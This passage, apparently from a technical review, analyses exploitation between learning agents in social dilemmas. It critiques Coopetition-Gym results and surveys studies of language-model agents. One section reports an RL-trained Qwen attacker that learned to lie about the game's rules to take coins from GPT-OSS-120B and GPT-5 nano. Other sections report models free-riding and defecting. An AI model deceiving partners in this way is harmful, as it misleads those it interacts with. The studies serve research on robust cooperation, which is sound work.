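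| First agent's training reward | +2 | +4 | +3 | +2 |

The reward change increases total payoff and the first agent's training reward in both worlds. Only the first agent's own payoff shows that the change leaves it exploited in one of them. The main effect on that payoff, +1.5, doesn't match the effect in either world, so with an interaction this large, an experimenter should report the result for each combination of reward and environment.

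The main effect of the reward change also depends on the agents' starting policies. If both agents start by cooperating, the selfish pair in the changing world keeps cooperating, and each agent gets 4. The reward change then lowers the first agent's payoff by 1 in the fixed world and has no effect in the changing one, so its main effect is −0.5 instead of +1.5. The experiment should therefore vary the starting policies too.

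Interactions are also harder to measure than main effects. If payoffs have a standard deviation of σ between seeds and each of the four cells has m seeds, the standard error is σ/√m for a main effect and 2σ/√m for an interaction, so an interaction needs four times as many runs for the same precision. In Commons Harvest at s = 0.25, the group's total payoff had a standard deviation of 48 apples. If all four cells varied that much, five seeds each would give the interaction a standard error of about 43 apples. With the standard deviation of 231 found at s = 0.46, the standard error would be about 207 apples, as large as the average total at that setting.

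### Moving trained policies between cells

The training reward affects payoffs only through learning, so changing it after training has finished doesn't alter what agents do or earn. An environment rule affects both what existing policies earn and which policies agents go on to learn. An experimenter can separate these two effects by taking policies trained in one cell and running them in another cell's environment with learning switched off.

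The pair in the bottom row of the first table gets −1 and 5 in the fixed world. If they move to the changing world with the same policies, the second agent's defections keep the world degraded, and they get −1 and 2. Once they learn again, they get 4 and 4. The rule itself lowered the second agent's reward by 3, and learning then raised it by 2. The first agent gained 5, all of it because its partner learned something new.

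The swap can also be done in the opposite direction, by putting policies trained in the changing world into the fixed world. They earn 4 and 4 there too, as long as neither agent keeps learning. Measured this way, the second agent's drop from 5 to 4 is due entirely to the change of policies, not to the rule. Both calculations are correct, because the rule matters only when an agent defects. A study that reports just one of them gives one split between rule and learning without telling the reader that the other calculation gives a different one.

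In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues moved peaceful and aggressive policies between settings in this way, but they had trained all of them with the same selfish reward. Swapping policies across training rewards instead tests whether cooperators from one cell can withstand a selfish agent from another. If the selfish agent does badly, it may only be because the map is unfamiliar to it, so the swap works best alongside a best-response test against the frozen cooperators.

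### Retraining and swapping as causal interventions

Retraining and swapping correspond to two kinds of intervention in the theory of causal games. A causal game is a diagram whose nodes represent agents' decisions, chance events and each agent's objective, and whose arrows show how these depend on each other. Each node has a mechanism, the rule that determines its value. In a Markov game, the transition rule is the mechanism for the next state, and the reward formula is the mechanism for each agent's training reward. These mechanisms are separate, so an experimenter can intervene on one without changing the other. The payoff can have its own node, which no agent needs to maximise.

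*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond et al., 2023) distinguishes interventions made before the agents choose their policies from those made afterwards. Agents can adapt to the first kind, as they do when an experimenter changes a rule and retrains them, but not to the second, which is what a policy swap tests. Whether a faster-growing orchard would end the exploitation can therefore depend on whether the agents are retrained in it or keep their old policies.

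*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to cases where each agent responds only to the changes it can see. An experimenter creates such a case by changing the regrowth rule and retraining four agents while the fifth stays frozen. The paper also treats an agent's way of choosing a policy as something an intervention can replace. Switching from Q-learning to PPO fits that description, so the diagram can include the learning algorithm alongside the reward and the transition rule.

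Causal games also let researchers check whether a result holds in all of a game's equilibria or only in some. If two selfish agents move from the fixed world to the changing one, cooperation lasts in some equilibria but not in others. If the first agent's s is also lowered, cooperation is the only equilibrium among policies that depend only on the state. However, whoever draws the diagram still has to decide whether a freeze or a fine belongs to the reward or the environment.

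### Partial crossings

Several experiments in earlier sections fill in part of such a table. Hughes and colleagues found that the more effective inequity penalty depended on whether the game was Clean Up or Harvest. But these games differ in almost every rule, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Wei and colleagues made a tighter comparison by testing their combined reward in two versions of Clean Up that differed only in how often cleaning succeeded.

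Yasir and colleagues tested two rewards in each of their eight Stag Hunt worlds, but they used a different learner, the single controller, with the second reward. Both arrangements failed in the same worlds, so the results showed no sign of an interaction between reward and environment.

None of these experiments trains agents on several rewards in several versions of the same environment and then reports what cooperators and defectors earned in every combination.

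### Coopetition-Gym: three rewards in twenty games

In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Pant and Yu (2026) crossed rewards, games and learning algorithms on a much larger scale. "Coopetition" is a business term for firms cooperating to create value while competing over how to divide it. The package contains 20 games with two to six agents, lasting 40 to 200 steps. At each step, each agent chooses how much of its endowment to contribute. Fixed interdependence, trust, collective action and reciprocity are each the focus of five games. Four of the 20 games imitate real relationships, including Samsung and Sony's joint venture to make LCD panels and Apple's App Store. Pant and Yu checked these four against the historical record and report matches of 82% to 98%.

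Agents can train on any of three rewards in each game. The private reward is the agent's own payoff π_i. The cooperative reward is the average payoff of all the agents. The integrated reward adds a share of every other agent's payoff:

$$U_i = \pi_i + \sum_{j \ne i} D_{ij}\,\pi_j$$

D_ij is the weight that agent i gives to agent j's payoff. In the LCD game, Sony gives Samsung's payoff a weight of 0.86 because Sony depended heavily on Samsung's factories, and Samsung gives Sony's payoff a weight of 0.64. Apart from scale, these weights create the same incentives as reward exchange with s = 0.54 for Sony and s = 0.61 for Samsung.

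Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms with seven random seeds in each combination, for roughly 6,500 runs after excluding one algorithm that doesn't suit two-agent games. Seven of the algorithms are independent learners. The other nine use centralised training, in which each agent's learner has access to all the agents' observations during training, but each agent later acts on its own.

The best feature of this design is that a given set of actions produces the same payoffs under all three rewards. But the games differ in number of agents, episode length and payoff rule all at once, so the experiment can show that the effect of a reward varies between games, but not which of these differences is responsible. Pant and Yu also report average returns for each algorithm, without separating cooperators from defectors, so the training results don't measure exploitation.

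In 15 of the 20 games, switching from private to integrated reward appears to change two things at once. In one version of the formula, the integrated reward has an extra term, absent from the private and cooperative rewards, that depends on trust, loyalty or reciprocity. In the collective-action games, for example, a fully loyal agent receives 80% of its teammates' average payoff and gets back 30% of the cost of its own effort. The term is zero in the five interdependence games.

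### A new leader in 11 of 20 games

The main result is that in 11 of the 20 games, the best algorithm under private reward came from a different class than the best algorithm under integrated reward.

Pant and Yu summarise their finding as centralised training outperforming independent learning under private reward, but their evidence shows the reverse. In the App Store game, the best independent learner beat the best centralised method by 8.1% under private reward, but trailed it by 1.7% under integrated reward and by 3.5% under cooperative reward. They add that nine of the 11 changes went in this direction. The version with numbers is probably the one to trust. They also contradict themselves about types of game. In their results under integrated reward, they report independent learners ahead in the trust and collective-action games, but in an earlier passage they describe them as level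 or ahead in the trust and reciprocity games.

Eleven changes out of 20 is also close to the ten we'd expect if a coin toss decided the leading class each time. The direction of the changes is more informative, since at least nine of 11 would go the same way by chance only about 6.5% of the time. Pant and Yu report that the pattern held with additional seeds in the App Store game, but the gap there is small, at 1.7%. Across the five reciprocity games, the 95% interval for the gap under integrated reward runs from −6.8% to +1.5%.

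The leader can change, even reliably, without any agent behaving differently. Pant and Yu appear to measure returns in whichever reward the agents trained on, and the two rewards can rank the same outcomes differently. Two invented outcomes for the LCD game illustrate this.

| Outcome | Sony's payoff | Samsung's payoff | Total under private reward | Total under integrated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
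| First algorithm | 10 | 5 | 15 | 25.7 |
| Second algorithm | 4 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 26.1 |

The first algorithm leads under private reward and the second leads under integrated reward, although neither policy has changed. The integrated total multiplies Samsung's payoff by 1.86 and Sony's by 1.64, and this difference is enough to reverse the ranking. Scoring every run by payoffs would remove the problem.

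Failed runs also affect the comparison. In the Apache game, which models volunteers on an open-source project, three of the nine centralised algorithms failed numerically in all 39 of their runs under integrated reward and all 39 under cooperative reward, but in only four of 39 under private reward. Pant and Yu leave failed runs out of the rankings, so fewer centralised algorithms are ranked under integrated and cooperative reward than under private reward.

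Pant and Yu tried to find the reason with a smaller experiment that crossed these three algorithms with three rewards, three learning rates and five seeds. All 135 runs failed at the same training step. They conclude that neither the reward nor the learning rate was responsible. The result does show that none of the changes they tried prevented the short runs from failing. But because every combination produced the same result, the experiment can't explain why the reward made such a difference in the long runs. In a later chapter, they say that the cause is still unknown.

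### Returns on two different scales

To measure how much the D terms matter, Pant and Yu divide the difference between the integrated and private returns by the integrated return:

$$\text{Contribution} = \frac{R_{\text{int}} - R_{\text{priv}}}{R_{\text{int}}}$$

Part of this ratio is simply the result of adding more payoffs together. Suppose that n agents have equal payoffs, give each other's payoffs a weight of D, and behave in exactly the same way under both rewards. The integrated return is then 1 + (n − 1)D times the private one, and the ratio becomes

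$$\frac{(n-1)D}{1+(n-1)D}$$

In the LCD game, where the average D is 0.75, the formula gives 43% without any change in behaviour. For four agents with D = 0.5, it gives 60%. Pant and Yu report a median of 59.7% for the collective-action games and medians between 24% and 31% for the other three types. They also find that the contribution in collective-action games grows with the number of agents roughly as 1 − 1/n. The formula gives exactly 1 − 1/n at D = 1 when no agent changes policy.

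Low values are misleading for the same reason. An algorithm that ignored the reward would score the mechanical value, which is well above 20% in many of these games. The ratios below 20% for four algorithms related to PPO and A2C therefore don't show that the reward hardly affected what they learned, as Pant and Yu conclude. A score below the mechanical value could mean that the agents earned less under integrated reward than under private reward. The five negative scores, all in trust games, are the clearest evidence of a real effect, because the change of scale raises the ratio whenever payoffs are positive.

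The same experiment allows a fairer comparison between the private reward and the cooperative reward. Averaged over the agents, both equal the average payoff, so their returns are on the same scale and any difference would have to come from what the agents did.

### The free-riding contribution

Pant and Yu claim that agents in the collective-action games cooperate more than self-interest predicts. This depends on knowing how much selfish agents would contribute. In their standard game, four agents contribute to a total of A, the group produces 25A^0.7, each agent receives a quarter of the product, and each unit an agent contributes costs it 1. A selfish agent stops contributing when another unit would bring it exactly 1:

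$$\frac{25 \times 0.7}{4}\,A^{-0.3} = 1, \qquad A = 4.375^{1/0.3} \approx 137$$

The 137 is the group's total, so each agent contributes about 34 out of a maximum of 50. Pant and Yu state that the equilibrium is about 3.53 each, but their formula doesn't give that number. As printed, it treats the 137 as one agent's contribution, which would exceed the maximum.

The correction reverses one of Pant and Yu's conclusions. ISAC, a version of soft actor–critic and the strongest independent learner, contributed between 35% and 45% in these games under integrated reward. Pant and Yu describe this as cooperation where a simple analysis predicts free-riding. If the percentages refer to the maximum of 50, ISAC's agents gave 17.5 to 22.5 each, far above 3.53 but well below 34. The integrated reward should have raised their contributions above 34, since it gives them a stake in their partners' payoffs.

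They also report that ISAC earned between 0.62% and 1.29% more than the best policy that always makes the same contribution. With the published constants, the group's payoff keeps rising until everyone gives 50, and each agent then gets 205. Agents giving 20 each would get only about 114, far less than under the best fixed policy. The formula, the contribution levels and the returns therefore can't all describe the same game. The software may use different rules from those in the paper, which describes production in TeamProduction in two incompatible ways. Until somebody resolves this, the results don't support any claim of cooperation above the equilibrium.

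### Audits that never run the trained agents

Pant and Yu also tested whether a defector could gain at its partners' expense. In the first of two audits, all the agents contribute the same fixed share of their endowment, and then one of them halves its contribution. The result counts as exploitative if that agent gains and the others lose. They found that exploitation was "algorithm-independent", with the same results for all 18 policies they audited. But the audit plays fixed actions and doesn't use the trained policies, so changing the algorithm can't change the result, as Pant and Yu acknowledge. They reasonably call the remaining pattern a structural property of each game, but they don't say how many of the tests were exploitative.

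The second audit varies when one agent stops contributing. All agents contribute half of their endowment until one stops, at some point between halfway through the episode and the end. Stopping was not exploitative in any of the 504 tests. (Nine stopping points, 20 games and three seeds would make 540 tests, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) When the agent instead reduced its contribution gradually over the last fifth of the episode, it gained at the others' expense in six games, but by no more than 0.41%.

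These figures are weak evidence that the games protect cooperators, because contributing half is a poor baseline for testing that. In the standard collective-action game, half is 25, which is less than the 34 a selfish agent would choose. An agent that cuts its contribution below 25 therefore lowers its own payoff even if no other agent reacts. The table uses the published payoff formula without the loyalty term.

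| Contribution of each agent | Payoff of each | Payoff of one that stops contributing | Payoff of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 132.0 | 128.4 | 103.4 |
| 50 | 205.0 | 208.5 | 158.5 |

When one agent defects from full contribution, it gains 3.5 and each of the others loses 46.5, which is exploitation in the strict sense. An audit that starts from a contribution of 25 would miss it.

The choice of reward could also hide exploitation, and Pant and Yu don't say which reward the audit's returns use. If it was the integrated reward, the defector's score includes a share of its partners' losses. Those losses total about 140 in the second row of the table, so a weight of just 0.03 on each partner's payoff would turn the defector's gain into a loss. The audit would then report no exploitation, even though the payoffs show it.

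Some of the games contain rules that could deter a defector. In the trust games, a strong defection removes 30% of a partner's trust, while an equally strong act of cooperation closes only 10% of the gap to full trust. If trust falls from 0.8 to 0.56, it takes eight such cooperative steps to recover. But a loss of future trust can't deter an agent from defecting in the last step, and the audit found no exploitation there either. The low baseline or the integrated reward would better explain the lack of exploitation in that step, unless the penalty takes effect within the same step.

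Pant and Yu use the audit's result of zero out of 504 to argue that ISAC's high returns didn't come from well-timed defection. The audit can't support this, because it didn't include ISAC's policies. A more useful test would put one selfish agent among partners trained under each reward, let all of them respond, and record every agent's payoff.

### Two grids in the Samsung–Sony game

The package includes two smaller experiments that stay within a single game, so they come closer to varying reward and environment independently. One is a grid of 480 runs in the LCD game that varies D, which is part of the training reward, and the size of a bonus for joint contributions, which is part of the payoff rule. Pant and Yu report how quickly the grid ran but give no results.

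The other experiment extends the LCD game by having each agent choose how much of the joint product to grab, from 0 to 1, as well as how much to contribute. Pant and Yu tested five values each for how much a grabber keeps and how much grabbing shrinks the shared pool. For each of the 25 combinations, they trained ISAC and independent PPO 30 times each, for a total of 1,500 runs.

Where grabbing did the least damage to the pool, doubling the grabber's share from 0.2 to 0.4 raised the average amount ISAC's agents grabbed from about 0.06 to 0.42. Independent PPO learned not to grab in most combinations. Pant and Yu increased its exploration bonus up to twentyfold in one combination, and most of those runs still ended with no grabbing. The learning algorithm therefore determined whether agents took from their partners in the same game with the same reward. All 1,500 runs used the integrated reward,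 so they don't show whether agents trained only on their own payoffs would have grabbed more.

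## Studies of language-model agents

Most of the learners described so far start with random policies, so any tendency to cooperate comes from the game. A language model has already learned from a huge amount of text, including discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, and its developers have usually trained it further to be helpful. It may therefore cooperate before it receives any reward. Its prompt can also set a goal that differs from the one the game rewards. For example, researchers can prompt an agent to care about the whole group in a game that rewards it only for the apples it eats itself.

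Prior training and the prompt are two more possible causes of exploitation. In many studies, the language model's weights stay fixed during play, so the model receives no training reward in the game. A change in the payoffs can then affect its behaviour only through the text it reads, such as the rules and the record of earlier rounds.

### Selfish training removes the initial cooperation

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three two-player games of ten rounds each. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, with the actions labelled A and B to make the game harder to recognise.

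In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. An item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see all the values. Each player claims a number of each item, and if the two claims for an item total more than ten, the game scales them down in proportion. In the third, Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins, and each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message before making its claim.

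In the two splitting games, a cooperator leaves each item to whichever player values it more, and a defector claims everything. The rules then give these average payoffs per round, assuming players in Trust-and-Split are honest about their hands. The last column gives the self-interest level s* for a single round.

| Game | T | R | P | S | s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
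| Split No-Comm | 141.7 | 127.5 | 82.5 | 68.3 | 0.81 |
| Trust-and-Split | 52.5 | 50 | 27.5 | 25 | 0.91 |

A single round of each game is a prisoner's dilemma. The incentive to defect is weakest in Trust-and-Split, where a defector gains 2.5 points and its partner loses 25.

The models trained against copies of themselves, each rewarded only for its own payoff, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This common method plays several games from the same starting conditions and reinforces the choices that led to better returns than in the other games. Every model learned to play greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's payoff started above that of mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In Trust-and-Split, agents learned to report their hands honestly but still claim all the coins.

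These runs used models with different prior training but kept the selfish reward. They ended in mutual defection, so no cooperators were left to exploit. The Split No-Comm prompt also instructed agents to maximise their own points, so it is unclear from the results whether a cooperative instruction would have slowed the decline in cooperation.

### Cooperators trained on the sum of payoffs

Piche and colleagues then changed the training reward in Trust-and-Split to the sum of both players' payoffs, which creates the same incentives as reward exchange with s = 0.5. Two agents trained this way got 49.9 each, almost the maximum. Against selfish agents, trained only on their own payoff, they got 17.5 and the selfish agents got 50.6.

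This is exploitation in the strict sense, although the selfish agent gained less than one point from it and the cooperator lost more than 32. The cooperator could have got 25 by claiming all the coins whenever it had the winning hand, so it gave away more than cooperation required. Both kinds of agent started from the same Qwen model and learned with the same algorithm in the same game, with eight seeds each, so the difference in reward explains why only one kind was exploitable.

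### Advantage Alignment

To train agents that cooperate without being exploitable, the researchers adapted Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping that Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks. An action's advantage is how much better the agent does after taking it than it does on average. Standard training makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage in round t with

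$$A_t^1 + \beta\gamma A_t^2 \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_k^1$$

where $A_t^2$ is the partner's advantage and β sets the strength of the extra term. The sum is a running total of how well agent 1 has done in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most. If the total is positive, training reinforces actions that help the partner. If it is negative, training reinforces actions that hurt the partner.

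Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its partner. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, a running total of +1.5 gives −1 + 0.45 × 2 × 1.5 = +0.35, so the agent becomes more likely to cooperate. With a running total of −1.5, the sum is −2.35, so the agent becomes much less likely to cooperate.

The method keeps the game's payoffs and rules the same but uses the partner's payoff in the learner's update, so it isn't purely a change of learner. The weight on that payoff can be positive or negative, depending on how the game has gone, whereas under reward exchange it is fixed and positive. The method needs the partner's payoffs only during training.

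The table shows the payoffs per round for Qwen agents, averaged over eight seeds. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and defectors followed fixed scripts. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators were the agents trained on summed rewards, and the defectors were the agents trained on selfish rewards.

| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
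| Advantage Alignment agent and defector | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

The Advantage Alignment agents learned to resist exploitation. They lost little to defectors, and the defectors got far less than mutual cooperation would have given them. But in Split No-Comm, the same agents exploited unconditional cooperators, scoring 134, compared with 127.5 for mutual cooperation.

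In both Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split, two of the eight seeds ended up greedy. If those two earned the payoff of mutual defection, the other six averaged about 119 of a possible 127.5 in Split No-Comm and 46 of 50 in Trust-and-Split. The method has succeeded with only one model family so far. All three runs on Olmo 3 7B, done without retuning, broke down into malformed text.

The agents trained with Advantage Alignment also had more varied partners, because in about half their games they faced earlier versions of themselves instead of the current one. This changes the environment, so it matters whether the new partners or the extra term produced the cooperation. Removing each in turn in Split No-Comm gave these average payoffs over three seeds.

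| | Current version only | Earlier versions too |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra term | About 82.5 | 83.5 |
| With the extra term | 82.7 | 111.4 |

In this game, neither changing the learning rule nor changing the choice of partners was enough on its own, so the two interacted. But in the prisoner's dilemma, adding the extra term to the learning rule was enough without using earlier versions as partners, and agents averaged 2.84 out of 3.

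### Training an attacker against a fixed model

Piche and colleagues also trained agents against partners whose weights were frozen. In the first test, they used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to maximise its own payoff in Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. The Qwen model did badly at first but began to exploit the larger model after about 50 training steps. On average over three seeds, its payoff then kept rising while GPT-OSS-120B's fell.

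The attacker sometimes lied about the rules. When it held scissors and the other agent held rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims, and its reasoning focused on arithmetic without considering that the attacker might be lying. An attacker trained against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, learned the same tactic in a single run.

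The researchers then trained a new attacker against frozen Advantage Alignment agents. On average over eight seeds, the attacker learned to cooperate, because those agents stopped cooperating with a greedy partner and resumed when the partner cooperated again. The attacker had the same selfish reward and played the same game in both tests, but its partners had been trained differently.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Advantage Alignment, though, because GPT-OSS-120B had received no training on this game from the researchers, whereas the other partners had trained on it extensively. An agent that always claimed every coin would also have resisted the attack. The attacker's learning to cooperate is stronger evidence for Advantage Alignment, since it would have had no reason to cooperate with an agent that always defected.

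A prompt alone didn't give the same protection. Piche and colleagues prompted an untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explained what that meant in each game. It followed the strategy in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't cooperate reliably in the other two games, where tit-for-tat required judging whether a claim was fair or a message was honest.

### Cooperator and defector roles in the prompt

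*OpenSocialJax* instead uses prompts to measure what kind of dilemma a game presents. It contains versions of Clean Up and Harvest whose maps and hidden rules change between episodes. In OpenCleanup, for example, agents must discover which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. Five agents play five trials of up to 400 steps under the same hidden rules. Their weights stay fixed, but they keep notes between trials.

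To draw Schelling diagrams, the researchers used GPT-6-Luna for all five agents and made each a cooperator or a defector. The cooperator's prompt said that it cared about the whole group and was willing to give up some of its own apples or points. The defector's prompt said that it cared only about its own score, but didn't forbid it to clean. The prompts were otherwise identical, and every agent was rewarded only for what it ate. The researchers tested groups with zero to five cooperators, using three seeds for each number.

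In OpenHarvest, defectors earned more than cooperators no matter how many other agents cooperated, so both greed and fear were present. In OpenCleanup, only greed was present. A defector among four cooperators earned more than it would have by cooperating, but a lone cooperator earned more than an agent in a group of five defectors. Because apples grow only if somebody cleans, an exploited cooperator can have a selfish reason to keep cooperating, as in Chicken.

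Assigning roles this way can provide evidence about the environment because both roles have the same reward rule. The gap between the curves shows how the game rewards the two kinds of behaviour. It doesn't isolate the reward lost by cleaning, because a cooperator told to give up apples may also leave more of them for others. Another model might interpret the same roles differently and produce different curves.

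The diagrams also can't show what agents would learn from their own payoffs, because GPT-6-Luna's weights didn't change and the prompt set each agent's goals. With further training on its own payoff, a cooperator might stop cleaning, or a defector might learn that cleaning raises its payoff when nobody else cleans. Testing this would require starting agents in both roles and training them all on the same selfish reward.

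### Exploitation between copies and between models

In its main experiments, *OpenSocialJax* assigns no roles and tells every agent that only its own score counts. It tests teams of five copies of the same model, with eight models and three seeds for each game. In most teams, fewer agents cleaned in later trials. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) and Gemma 4 31B (Google) kept their total cleaning high, which suggests a division of labour. Teams of four other models cleaned less and also earned less, which looks more like free-riding.

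Identical agents could end up with very different rewards. According to notes from the second trial of one OpenCleanup episode, one copy of GPT-6-Luna ate 39 apples without cleaning, while another cleared 49 patches of waste and ate nothing. Both had the same weights, instructions and reward rule, so the difference must have come from where they started and what happened during play.

The researchers then put five different models in the same game. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning and earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies. The models that cleaned least gained most compared with their own teams. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, so the total again hid the loss to the agent doing the work. (These comparisons are with each model's own team, not with mutual cooperation, so they don't establish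 exploitation in the strict sense.)

In OpenHarvest, Claude stopped holding back. It wrote in its notes that "Apples held back mostly go to others", and its payoff fell to the other models' level. This matches the Schelling diagrams, since Claude kept cooperating in the game without fear and stopped in the game with it. However, the diagrams came from GPT-6-Luna, so the match is only indirect evidence.

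These experiments changed which models played together, so they varied both the agents' prior training and the partners they met. The hidden rules also varied, but only between seeds, and the researchers didn't compare them, so the results can't show which rules made exploitation more likely.

### Public goods games with different models

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared models more directly in a public goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common fund with a multiplier of 1.6. Agents also chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, they could pay 1 token to give another member 1 token or take away 3.

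The last column of the table shows how often agents contributed five tokens or fewer. The results are averages over five runs, except for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, which had one run each.

| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
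| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation and may even impair it. However, the models also differ in many other ways, including size and training data. The three reasoning-effort settings of o3-mini allow a closer comparison. The average contribution rose with effort, though free-riding was also most common at the highest setting. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

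They also varied the environment and the prompt for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, with one run per change. Llama contributed at least 85% of its tokens under every change. Raising the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5 meant that, in a group of seven, each contributed token returned 0.36 to its contributor instead of 0.23, yet o1-mini's average contribution fell from 5.4 to 1.4 tokens. A selfish player would still do better by keeping each token, so this was a weak test of whether incentives mattered. When the prompt described the game as a community project, free-riding by o1-mini fell from 69% to 46%.

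Every group contained copies of a single model, so the study shows that prior training affects contributions but does not show how Llama would have done among agents like o1-mini.

Selecting on payoffs can produce defectors even when the model's weights stay fixed. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites an experiment that evolved the prompts instead. Agents ended up defecting when prompts were selected for individual success, but selection between groups kept them prosocial.

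### A team reward tested with and without punishment

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents. Every agent in a team received the same reward, based on what the team achieved. The researchers saved versions of the model at different points in training and tested them in social dilemmas that weren't part of that training.

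In a public goods game without punishment, agents contributed 81% of their tokens after 100 training steps, 31% after 150, and about half after 200, when training ended. When agents could punish each other, they contributed between 94% and 97% at every stage. The effect of further training therefore depended on whether agents could punish each other, although contributions with punishment had little room to rise.

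The drop was especially clear in the last round, when no one can respond to a defection. Without punishment, the share of runs in which nobody contributed in that round rose from 23% at step 100 to 71% from step 150 onwards. Training on a team reward evidently didn't give the agents a lasting habit of contributing in other games.

In another game, fear seems to explain the decline in cooperation better than greed does. The game was a stag hunt with eight agents, where the hunt succeeded only if at least six chose the stag, while a hare gave a guaranteed payoff. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% over training. Agents' written reasoning mentioned the safety of the hare more often, but explicitly selfish language didn't increase.

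In a shared fishery, by contrast, agents at every stage asked for between 1.00 and 1.06 times the sustainable catch, and the stock never collapsed. They were told the sustainable catch, whereas agents in OpenHarvest had to work out how much they could safely pick.

Zarov and colleagues varied the amount of prior training and, in the public goods game, the rules. They didn't train the same base model on individual rewards, so either the team reward or some other part of the training could have caused the fall in contributions.
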